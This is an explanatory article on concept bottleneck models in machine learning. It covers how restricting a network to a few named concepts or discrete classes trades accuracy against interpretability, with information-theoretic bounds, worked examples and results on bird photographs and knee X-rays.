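# Interpretability and accuracy when a neural model must use a few named latent factors or discrete classes

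## What it means to restrict a model to a few named variables

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes every prediction from a short list of variables that people can name. A standard image classifier goes from pixels to an answer through layers of hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which nobody can interpret. A concept bottleneck model first fills in a list such as "black wing: yes; hooked beak: no" and then computes its answer from the list alone. A person can read the list, change any entry they disagree with, and see whether the answer changes. The model may be less accurate, because it can't use information that the list leaves out.

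Around 2009, researchers built face and animal recognisers that used human-defined attributes as an intermediate step, but networks trained directly from pixels to answers soon overtook them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design for modern networks and gave it its present name. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on these models, over 80% of which deal only with images. Other models restrict information differently, for example through a choice among a dozen internal states, and the same question about accuracy applies to them.

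### Encoder, bottleneck and predictor

Much of this research uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The photographs are labelled for visible attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues used 112 of these attributes, each marked as present or absent.

The encoder *g*, a large image network, takes a photograph *x* and returns 112 scores, one per attribute. These scores are the bottleneck. The predictor *f* takes the scores and returns a species, so the whole model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). The predictor is a single linear layer with a separate set of weights for each species. It computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species and returns the species with the highest sum. Because the predictor receives only the scores, two photographs with identical scores must be assigned the same species.

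People can interpret only the second half of such a model. They can see that the encoder predicted a striped chest and how much this counted towards each species, but how the encoder gets from pixels to "striped chest" is as opaque as in any other network.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a small model that separates two sparrow species by six attributes: warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides, crested head, white throat and striped chest. In their illustration, the encoder fails to detect the striped chest and the predictor identifies the wrong species. When the user switches "striped chest" on, the predictor runs again and identifies the correct one.

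### Latent factors, concepts and discrete classes

A latent factor is any variable inside the model, continuous or discrete, that summarises some aspect of the input. A concept is a latent factor with a human-readable name. A concept's value can be hard (exactly 0 or 1) or soft (a probability or score such as 0.8).

A discrete class is a latent variable that takes one of a finite number of values, such as "state 2 of 3" or one entry from a codebook, a fixed list of codes that the model learns. Wing colour could be a single discrete class with the values red, black and brown. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that designers usually split a variable with *k* values into *k* yes-or-no concepts. This split can let the bottleneck hold more information, since eight yes-or-no variables distinguish up to 256 cases,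 while one variable with eight values distinguishes only eight.

Variables can be named before or after training. In the bird model, people chose the attributes and labelled the photographs before the encoder learned to reproduce the labels. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead started with an ordinary trained bird classifier and looked for concepts to name inside it. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's internal activations. This second network rebuilds each set of activations from a few of its many units. For each unit, a language model that accepts images compared ten photographs that activated the unit strongly with ten that did not, and proposed a name. De Santis and colleagues treated the name only as a hypothesis. They then had the language model label up to about 1,000 images for each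 concept and trained a new bottleneck on those labels.

Some designs combine variables named in advance with variables interpreted after training. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) starts from 226 named attributes for the bird photographs and merges them into eight nodes during training. The nodes have no names, so a reader interprets each one from a word cloud of the attributes that contribute most to it.

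An experimenter who names the variables before training has labels to check the encoder against. When the names are added after training, the labels often come from the same automated process as the names. De Santis and colleagues concede that high scores against such labels show only that the concepts are consistent and learnable.

### Three measures of size

Papers use "the number of concepts" for at least three quantities. The width, *K*, is the number of latent factors in the bottleneck, or the number of values if the bottleneck is a single discrete class. The active count is the number of factors switched on for one input. The number of effective concepts, or NEC, comes from Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*. It is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight in the predictor for each output class. With *C* classes and a weight *W<sub>rk</sub>* from concept *k* to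 class *r*:

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[W_{rk}\neq 0]$$

An invented model with six attributes and three species shows how much these numbers can differ. The table's second column describes one photograph, and the other columns give the predictor's weights.

| Attribute | Present in the photograph | Weight for species A | Weight for species B | Weight for species C |
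|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Black wing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Hooked beak | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Striped chest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White throat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Crest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The width is 6. The active count for this photograph is 4. Species A has two non-zero weights, B has three and C has one, so the NEC is (2 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 2. The model chooses species A because its total is 3, compared with 1 for B and 2 for C. Retraining the predictor so that every attribute had a non-zero weight for every species would raise the NEC to 6 without changing the width or the active count.

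The differences are larger in real models. The bird model of De Santis and colleagues has a width of 278. The autoencoder that supplied its concepts had an average of 7.7 of its 512 units active per photograph. When they pruned the predictor to an NEC of 5, 253 of the 278 concepts still had a non-zero weight for at least one species. A reader therefore has to consider about five names to understand the rule for one species, and 253 to audit the whole model.

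NEC is also a stricter limit when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the entire model, however varied the images within a class are. De Santis and colleagues therefore proposed a count based on individual decisions. For each image and class, they multiply every concept score by its weight, rank the products by size, and count how many it takes to reach 95% of the total. Their bird model averages five by this measure but uses 271 concepts in total.

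The number of active concepts depends on the cutoff for counting a soft value as "on". In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) attach a gate to every concept and call the concept active when the gate's value reaches a chosen threshold. The count also varies from image to image. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (2023) treats this variation as an advantage over a fixed number of concepts for each class, because some images need more description than others.

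Comparisons between papers, and sometimes within one, can mix these measures. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports width for its own method but the number of active features for a competing method that uses an entire autoencoder dictionary. The bottleneck in Kazmierczak and colleagues' model is small by width, with eight nodes, but a reader has to understand those nodes through 226 attributes.

### Three ways to train the two parts

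Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, and the choice affects both accuracy and the meaning of the concepts.

In independent training, the encoder learns to predict attributes from photographs, while the predictor separately learns to predict species from the true attribute labels. The predictor receives the encoder's output only when the model is in use, and that output contains errors that were absent from the predictor's training data.

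Sequential training trains the encoder first, freezes it, and then trains the predictor on the encoder's actual output. This lets the predictor adapt to the encoder's recurring errors. If the encoder often mistakes shadows for stripes, for instance, the predictor can learn to give stripes less weight.

Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise a single sum over the training examples:

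$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the task loss, which measures how wrong the species prediction is. The second is the concept loss, which adds up the errors on the individual attributes and is weighted by λ. As λ approaches zero, the attribute labels no longer affect training and the model becomes a standard classifier. As λ grows without limit, the scheme approaches sequential training. For the birds, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01. Because this factor applies to each of the 112 attribute losses, their combined weight is 1.12, compared with 1 for the species loss.

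Joint training lets the encoder depart from an attribute's stated meaning when that helps identify the species. This tends to raise accuracy, but it is also one source of leakage, which occurs when a concept's value contains information that its name doesn't cover.

### Measuring accuracy

Classification accuracy is the share of inputs the model classifies correctly. When some classes are much rarer than others, researchers often prefer balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class.

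Log loss, also called cross-entropy, takes the model's confidence into account. It is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the correct class. Using natural logarithms, a model that gives the right species a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on that photograph, and one that gives it 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. Both predictions count as correct when measuring accuracy. A bottleneck can therefore discard useful information and raise the log loss before classification accuracy drops. Log loss is also the usual training objective for classifiers and the measure that connects most directly to information theory.

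In either case, the accuracy lost to a bottleneck is the difference in accuracy between a model without the restriction and one with it. The comparison is fair only if both models start from the same underlying image network. The methods tested in *AnyBottle* are built on different networks, so the paper compares the gap between each method and its own unrestricted model rather than raw accuracies.

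### Measuring interpretability

No single number plays the same role for interpretability. The most common measure is concept accuracy, the share of concept values that match the labels. Panousis and Marcos object that it overstates how good a model is when most concepts are absent from most images. Suppose a photograph shows 10 out of 100 attributes. An encoder that marks all 100 absent has a concept accuracy of 90%. An encoder that marks five present, four of them correctly, scores only slightly higher, at 93%, although its output is far more useful. Panousis and Marcos prefer precision, the share of the concepts marked active that are actually present, which is 80% for the second encoder. Precision does not penalise this encoder for the six attributes it missed, which they accept because they think a short description can be incomplete and still informative.

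Both measures depend on the labels, and the bird labels have known faults. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found CUB in 72 of 123 papers published since 2020 and list noisy, missing and subjective annotations among its problems. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. A bird photographed from behind can be labeled "striped chest" even though its chest is hidden. Concept accuracy on these labels therefore partly measures how well predictions match a description of the species rather than the individual picture.

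A variable with high concept accuracy may also encode other information. Almudévar and colleagues distinguish between a variable encoding all of its concept and encoding only its concept. Standard training enforces only the first requirement, so a variable could in principle encode the whole photograph and still predict "striped chest" perfectly.

Correcting concepts is a more practical test. The experimenter replaces some of the encoder's values with the true ones, reruns the predictor, and records the change in task accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues define this change as accuracy after correction minus accuracy before it, with a fixed limit on how many concepts a person may correct. They also compare the model with an unrestricted one, which is necessary because a model can gain a lot from correction and still be the worse choice. For example, if correction raises a model's accuracy from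 60% to 75% but an unrestricted model reaches 80% without help, the user is still worse off with the restricted model.

Interpretability is also measured by the size of an explanation, which assumes that people follow short explanations more easily than long ones. Testing that assumption requires experiments with people. Bogani and colleagues asked 705 participants to classify emails or birds under four conditions: without help, with only the model's answer, with the answer and the concepts, or with concepts they could edit. The researchers measured participants' accuracy, confidence and trust in the model.

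### The question of cost

The question is how much accuracy a model loses as its bottleneck becomes smaller, more discrete or more faithful to its names. A designer can change these properties separately. Cutting the list from 112 attributes to 20 makes the bottleneck smaller. Rounding a score of 0.8 to 1 makes it more discrete without changing its width. Raising λ in joint training ties the values more closely to their labels without changing the bottleneck's width or discreteness. If an experiment changes two of these properties at once, it is unclear which one caused any loss of accuracy.

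Knab and colleagues trace the conflict between accuracy and interpretability to sufficiency, the condition that the input should add no information about the output once the concepts are known. The literature also calls this completeness. If the listed concepts are not sufficient, the designer can accept a less accurate model, or recover the accuracy with more concepts or a more complicated predictor, though either makes the model somewhat harder to understand.

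## When a small bottleneck must lose accuracy and when it need not

A bottleneck must reduce accuracy when it discards information relevant to the answer that its remaining variables don't supply. Information theory gives the size of this loss, and neither a better predictor nor more training data can reduce it. A predictor that is too simple for the concepts adds to the loss. A restriction that keeps the model from overfitting can offset the loss, or even make the model more accurate than it would be without the bottleneck.

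### The information gap

Let *X* be the input, such as a photograph, *Y* the correct output, such as the species it shows, and *C* the values in the bottleneck. The entropy *H*(*Y*) measures how uncertain *Y* is before anyone sees the input. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains after seeing *X*. It is zero if every photograph determines the species, and positive if some blurred photographs could show either of two species.

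*H*(*Y*|*X*) is also the lowest log loss that any model can reach from the input. If *p* stands for the true probabilities and *q* for the model's, the model's expected log loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y|X)] = H(Y|X) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot|X)\,\|\,q(\cdot|X))\big]$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. By the same reasoning, a predictor that receives only *C* can do no better than *H*(*Y*|*C*).

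The encoder computes *C* from *X*, so *C* adds nothing for someone who already has *X*. This means that *H*(*Y*|*X*) equals *H*(*Y*|*X*,*C*), and the unavoidable rise in log loss is

$$H(Y|C) - H(Y|X) = H(Y|C) - H(Y|X,C) = I(X;Y|C) \ge 0$$

The conditional mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*|*C*) is the average amount by which seeing the photograph would reduce uncertainty about the species for someone who already knows the concept values. It is zero exactly when the concepts are sufficient.

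The result is a form of the data processing inequality, *I*(*C*;*Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*), where *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the information that the input carries about the output. Processing an input can lose information about the answer but can't create any. The inequality applies only to values computed from the photograph. A person who corrects "striped chest" for a bird photographed from behind may know something that the photograph doesn't show, so a corrected model can be more accurate than the best possible model that uses only the photograph.

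When a bottleneck raises log loss, classification accuracy also falls only if the bottleneck merges inputs that have different best guesses. Suppose half the photographs of two species, A and B, are sharp and half are blurred. A sharp photograph shows species A with probability 0.9, and a blurred one with probability 0.6. If the bottleneck merges the two kinds, the probability of species A becomes 0.75 for every photograph. The best log loss rises from 0.50 to 0.56 (in natural logarithms), but accuracy stays at 75% because the best guess is species A either way. If the blurred photographs showed species A with probability 0.4 instead, the best guess for them would be species B, and merging would cut accuracy from 75% to 65%.

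The same definition works for models that follow a process over time. In *Constrained latent state modeling*, Quellec (2026) calls a latent state sufficient if it gives the same forecast of future observations as the whole past would. Quellec pairs sufficiency with minimality, which means that the state carries as little information about the past as possible. These two requirements conflict when the future depends on many details of the past. Very small recurrent networks can exploit cases where it depends on few details and the requirements needn't conflict.

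Image tasks usually show a positive gap. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, call it inevitable in practice because designers can rarely list everything that matters for a task. Skirzyński and colleagues studied robot classification with a list of concepts that they knew lacked the shape of the feet. They tested three models that also pass unlisted image information to the predictor. None outperformed an ordinary network, even with perfect corrections to the listed concepts.

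### From width to capacity

A single discrete class with *K* values can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits, a limit that it reaches only when all *K* values are equally common. A set of *d* binary factors has 2<sup>*d*</sup> combinations and can carry at most *d* bits. The bottleneck can't hold more information about the output than it holds in total, so for *K* possible codes

$$I(C;Y) \le H(C) \le \log_2 K \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad H(Y|C) \ge H(Y) - \log_2 K$$

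Identifying one of 200 equally common bird species requires log<sub>2</sub> 200 = 7.64 bits. Seven binary factors carry at most 7 bits, so the log loss is at least 0.64 bits.

The predictor assigns one species to each code, so with 128 codes it can predict at most 128 of the 200 species. It misclassifies every bird from the other 72. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 128/200, or 64%, even if the encoder never makes a mistake.

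| Binary factors | Codes | Highest possible accuracy | Lowest possible log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16% | 2.64 |
| 6 | 64 | 32% | 1.64 |
| 7 | 128 | 64% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 256 | 100% | 0 |

When some species are more common than others, accuracy can be at most the combined share of the *K* most common ones. If 16 species made up 90% of all photographs, a model with four binary factors could reach up to 90% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy would still be at most 16/200, or 8%, because it could never name the other 184 species.

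Eight factors remove the limit in principle, but only if the designer can choose the codes freely. The designer could number the species from 0 to 199 and write each number in binary. Eight digits would identify every species, but a reader could not say what each digit means. With named attributes, the designer cannot choose how common each one is in nature. An attribute present in 10% of birds carries at most 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an attribute present in half of them. Eight attributes at 10% carry at most 3.75 bits, about half of the 7.64 bits the task requires, so at least 17 would be needed. Attributes that tend to occur together, such as hooked beaks and talons, carry less information than the sum of their separate amounts.

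With longer lists, the number of attributes no longer limits accuracy. The 112 attributes in the bird model of Koh and colleagues can carry up to 112 bits, far more than the 7.64 needed to distinguish 200 species. Any unavoidable loss of accuracy in such a model comes from which attributes are on the list and how well the encoder detects them.

All these limits assume hard values. A single soft score with enough decimal places could encode the species number, so width alone does not limit the accuracy of a soft bottleneck.

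### When the predictor is too simple

A model can also fail even when its concepts are sufficient, if its predictor can't combine them as the task requires. Debot and Marra illustrate this with two binary concepts, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>, and an output equal to their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is present. The concepts determine the output completely, so the information gap is zero.

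A linear predictor computes *w*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + *b* and outputs 1 if the result is positive. To be right when only one concept is present, it needs *w*<sub>1</sub> + *b* > 0 and *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* > 0, which add up to *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b* > 0. To be right when neither or both are present, it needs *b* ≤ 0 and *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* ≤ 0, which add up to *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b* ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both conditions. If the four combinations are equally common, a linear rule gets at most three of them right, for an accuracy of 75%. A linear logistic predictor then minimizes its log loss by setting both weights to zero and giving every case a probability of 0.5.

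The expected log loss of a bottleneck model therefore has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y|C)] = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y|C) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot|C)\,\|\,q(\cdot|C))\big]$$

A bottleneck model's error comes from the uncertainty in the task itself, the information that the bottleneck discards, and the predictor's failure to use what it receives. A designer can reduce the last part without changing the information the encoder provides. In the exclusive-or example, adding a third concept *c*<sub>3</sub>, "both are present", solves the problem because the required output is exactly *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − 2*c*<sub>3</sub>. *c*<sub>3</sub> adds no information, since *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> already determine it. Accuracy can therefore rise with the bottleneck's width even when the extra factors are redundant.

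Debot and Marra found both kinds of loss in experiments. In MNIST-Addition, where the model must add two handwritten digits shown in pictures, the digits are sufficient concepts, but models with linear or similarly limited predictors were very inaccurate when they had to rely on the digits alone. Models with a neural predictor reached high accuracy from the same concepts, but nobody can read their final step. A rule-based predictor also failed at first, but it became nearly perfect after Debot and Marra changed how it learned its rules, so a predictor could be both readable and accurate. In CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, the attribute labels are insufficient for the task, and changing the predictor cannot fix that.

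A readable rule may also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) give an example from learning theory in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. Each rule joins three conditions with "or", and each condition joins attributes with "and", as in "(red wing and hooked beak) or (crest and no stripes) or (white throat)". If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn such rules in this form. An efficient algorithm can learn a rule that makes the same predictions if it may write the rule as one long "and" over triples of attributes. With *n* attributes there are (2*n*)<sup>3</sup> possible triples, or 8,000 for *n* = 10, so few people could follow the long rule.

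### Why the loss can be zero or negative

The information gap compares the best possible predictors. A real model learns from a limited number of examples, and a flexible one may fit chance patterns in its training data. Dziugaite and colleagues build their analysis on this difference. They assume only that people have marked some of the available classifiers as interpretable, and they leave interpretability itself undefined. They then compare a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training errors from the whole class with one that picks it from the marked subset.

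The error of the chosen classifier then splits into approximation error, which is the error of the best classifier in the class, and estimation error, which is the additional error from choosing on the basis of limited data. The approximation error of the subset is never lower, because its best member also belongs to the full class. Its estimation error is often lower, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit noise. A standard upper bound on estimation error is proportional to

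$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC} + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where *m* is the number of training examples and δ the probability that the bound fails. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way.

Invented figures show how the comparison can reverse as data accumulate.

| | All classifiers | Interpretable classifiers |
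|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 10% | 12% |
| Estimation error, 500 examples | 15% | 6% |
| Total error, 500 examples | 25% | 18% |
| Estimation error, 50,000 examples | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Total error, 50,000 examples | 11.5% | 12.6% |

The restriction improves accuracy by seven points with 500 examples and lowers it by about one point with 50,000. Even with scarce data, the advantage isn't certain. If the full class contains a nearly perfect classifier, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/*m* instead of 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of examples. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, and the flexibility of the full class is 100 and that of the subset is 25. Ignoring constants, the estimation error is 100/10,000, or 1%, for the full class at the faster rate and √(25/10,000), or 5%, for the subset at the slower rate.

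*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an extra constraint on a concept bottleneck. The constraint improves the guarantee on test error only if it reduces the complexity term by more than it raises the training error. Even then, the constrained model may not be better, because the guarantees with and without the constraint are both upper bounds. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) restricts information more directly, by penalising the mutual information between input and concepts during training. The version that explicitly controlled mutual information predicted both concepts and classes more accurately than a simplified version that did not.

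In *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive how sample size affects the error of a simplified bottleneck. They start from CLIP, a pretrained network that represents images and text in a common space. Each concept is a direction in that space, and a linear predictor uses the concept scores instead of the full representation. In their theorem, a smaller set of concepts lowers the error relative to the unrestricted predictor, but any part of the true rule that the concepts can't express adds a penalty that grows with the number of training examples.

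Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, fits this pattern. They used GPT-4 to generate the concepts and CLIP to score each image by its similarity to each concept's text. Sets of fewer than 100 concepts did best with few training images, and sets of more than 200 did best with many.

The restriction helped more when the test images differed from the training images. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs with most of the cats indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. They checked by hand that no concept described the surroundings. The concept model beat the predictor that used the whole CLIP representation, and its lead grew as the imbalance became more extreme. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which guarantees that the full representation contains at least as much information about the animal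 as the concepts do, but not that a classifier trained on it will ignore the surroundings. The gain depends on knowledge from outside the training set, since someone had to know that the surroundings were irrelevant.

### The argument that no tradeoff is necessary

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, prior arrests and loan payments. Rudin says that logistic regression or a short list of rules often performs about as well as a deep network on such data when it is properly prepared.

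One of Rudin's examples is predicting rearrest. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules, produced a three-rule model based on age, sex and number of prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors and used in US courts. COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, so we can learn little from this comparison alone about what flexible models can do. But Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones are about equally accurate on this task.

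Rudin also objects to comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The larger improvements came when the researchers interpreted the results, found errors in the data and reprocessed it. An interpretable model that starts slightly less accurate can end up more accurate after this process.

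Rudin argues that accurate and interpretable models exist for so many problems because a limited dataset usually leaves many models almost equally accurate, and a large and varied collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) similarly states that a tradeoff arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one, so the user must give up some accuracy to get an interpretable model.

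Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) formalize this in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. They define the Rashomon set as all models whose training error is within a tolerance θ of the best model's. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all available models that belong to this set.

To see why the ratio matters, suppose a complex class has 100,000 models and the simple models are a random sample of them. If 1% of the complex class is nearly optimal, 526 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that the best simple model comes with a performance guarantee close to the best complex one. If only 0.1% is nearly optimal, the same chance requires 5,156. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would choose interpretable models at random. They use the sample to represent simple models spread fairly evenly among the complex ones.

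Their more realistic theorem replaces the lottery with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and the loss must be smooth, so that models that behave similarly have similar errors. Under these conditions, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models. The conclusion can fail without the first condition, because the simple models may all lie in a part of the class where no model is accurate.

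Practitioners usually can't verify these conditions, so Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign. If several different standard algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. On all 52 public datasets they examined, more complex model classes first reduced the training error and then stopped reducing it, while the Rashomon ratio fell. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives noisy data as another reason to expect simpler models to perform well, even when the amount of noise is unknown.

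### What changes when the names are fixed

None of these arguments requires the model to use a particular list of concepts, and a fixed list can break the condition that simple models lie close to all the good ones. For example, if two equally common bird species differ only in leg colour and the list omits leg colour, any model that uses only the listed concepts must misclassify at least half of these birds. Among 200 equally common species, one such pair lowers the best possible accuracy by half a percentage point, and ten pairs lower it by five. The Rashomon set may be very large, but that doesn't help if every accurate model in it uses leg colour.

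The argument does carry over when the input is redundant. If wing pattern and beak shape each identify the species, a list of concepts that includes either one is sufficient. Designers who can choose their concepts freely are more likely to find a sufficient list than those who must use a given one.

Rudin's tabular examples avoid most of this difficulty because the named variables are the inputs. A rule about age uses a value from a column, whereas a rule about striped chests needs an encoder to find the stripes. In Rudin's image example, a network compares parts of a photograph with typical parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from, but it selects its own comparison parts during training and doesn't have to match a list of names. The grid project also depended on being free to revise the data.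 A designer who discovers that leg colour is missing can add it, but then the list is no longer fixed.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained ten models together on a fixed list of concepts to produce different concept scores while staying accurate. All ten had to remain within a tolerance equivalent to about 1.5 percentage points in task accuracy and the same in concept accuracy. In animal photographs, some models recognised beavers mainly by the absence of traits such as stripes, and others gave more weight to small size and gnawing teeth.

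Feng and colleagues then counted the concepts that ranked among the ten most important in at least one model, and found 63 for the birds and 59 for the animals. For CelebA they found six, but they had supplied only six, so the models had almost no room to differ. The study shows that many explanations can work equally well within a restricted class. But it measured accuracy against another concept bottleneck model, so it does not show that the restricted class is as accurate as an unrestricted one.

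The statistical analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues requires people to decide which classifiers are interpretable without looking at the training data. A list of names written in advance meets that condition, but names attached after training may not, unless people judge interpretability using separate data. Dziugaite and colleagues leave open the case where the choice depends on the training data.

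However, a fixed list doesn't guarantee the smaller estimation error. The CLIP experiments froze the pretrained representation and trained only a small predictor, so using fewer concepts made the model less flexible. A bottleneck with a large trainable encoder can still overfit in the encoder. The concept labels limit this overfitting, but they are additional training data that the analysis doesn't include. Koh and colleagues found that an ordinary network also became more accurate when it was trained to predict the concepts as an extra task. A concept model may therefore beat a network trained without concept labels because of the labels rather than the bottleneck.

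## The measured accuracy cost of named concepts

In 2020, Koh and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it must use named concepts. They found no loss on knee X-rays and a loss of 2 to 7 percentage points on bird photographs, depending on the training scheme. Researchers have since replaced hand-labelled attributes with long lists written by language models, and they report losses of under 2 to 26 points on the same bird photographs. These studies differ in bottleneck size, underlying network and baseline.

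### Knee X-rays and birds

The X-ray data contained 36,369 examples from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collects records of people at risk of knee arthritis. The model predicted the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of the arthritis's severity. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3. Their bottleneck had ten concepts that radiologists had also rated, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grades. For the birds, they used 112 attributes and measured the share of photographs the model misclassified.

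Three unrestricted networks served as baselines for the three training schemes. The first, the standard network, has the same layers as the bottleneck model, including a narrow layer of 10 or 112 units, but learns without concept labels. The second is the standard network without the narrow layer. The third, the multitask network, learns to predict the concepts as an extra task but doesn't have to base its answer on them.

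| Model | Knee X-rays (RMSE, in grades) | Birds (misclassified) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network without the narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the X-rays, the sequential and joint bottlenecks were slightly more accurate than the standard network. The extra labels probably account for much of the gain, since the multitask network did almost as well. The task also suits a bottleneck unusually well because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade, so the ten concepts are close to sufficient by design.

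On the bird photographs, the joint bottleneck was 2.4 points less accurate than the standard network, and the other two schemes were 6.5 and 6.8 points less accurate. The multitask network is arguably the fairer baseline because it learned from the same labels, and the joint model was 3.7 points less accurate than that network. Removing the narrow layer from the standard network hardly changed its error, so the loss comes from tying the 112 values to named attributes rather than from having only 112 of them. The encoders got about 3% of attribute values wrong, or three to four attributes per photograph.

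The form of the concept values also affected accuracy. The joint bird model had an error of 19.9% when it passed raw scores to its predictor. When Koh and colleagues passed probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, the error rose to 22.4%. They suspect that the conversion makes training harder.

A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the X-rays performed about as well as the standard network trained on all of them. But each X-ray had ten concept ratings as well as a grade, so the smaller training set still contained nearly three times as many labels. On the birds, the joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard network when data were scarce, but the independent and sequential models were less accurate than the standard network at every training set size.

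Koh and colleagues sketched a reason for the saving, using linear regression. Suppose the input has *d* dimensions, the *k* concepts are noisy linear functions of the input, and the target is a noisy linear function of the concepts. Excess error is the part of the error that comes from having limited data. With many training examples, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a direct regression, is at most

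$$\frac{k/d+r}{1+r}$$

Here *r* is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the target. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and *r* = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1, or 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the bound rises to about 0.5. The calculation assumes that the target depends on the input only through the concepts, which is roughly true when radiologists grade knees.

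Despite the lost accuracy, a model with named concepts may let a user reduce its error by correcting them. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the ten predicted knee concepts with the radiologists' values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3, far below that of any unrestricted network. When they corrected all ten, the independent model benefited most because its predictor had learned from true concept values.

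In the other experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Each attribute occurs in many species, so it appeared against many backgrounds during training, which made the background a poor clue to the attribute. They warn that an arbitrary list of concepts would not necessarily give the same protection.

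### From hand-labelled attributes to generated lists

Few datasets come with concept labels for every image. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou avoided needing them by starting with a trained network. For each concept, they collected 50 pairs of images, usually from a different dataset, with one image in each pair showing the concept and the other not. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups in the network's representation, and used the direction perpendicular to its boundary to represent the concept. The bottleneck scores a new image along each of these directions, and a sparse linear predictor turns the scores into an answer.

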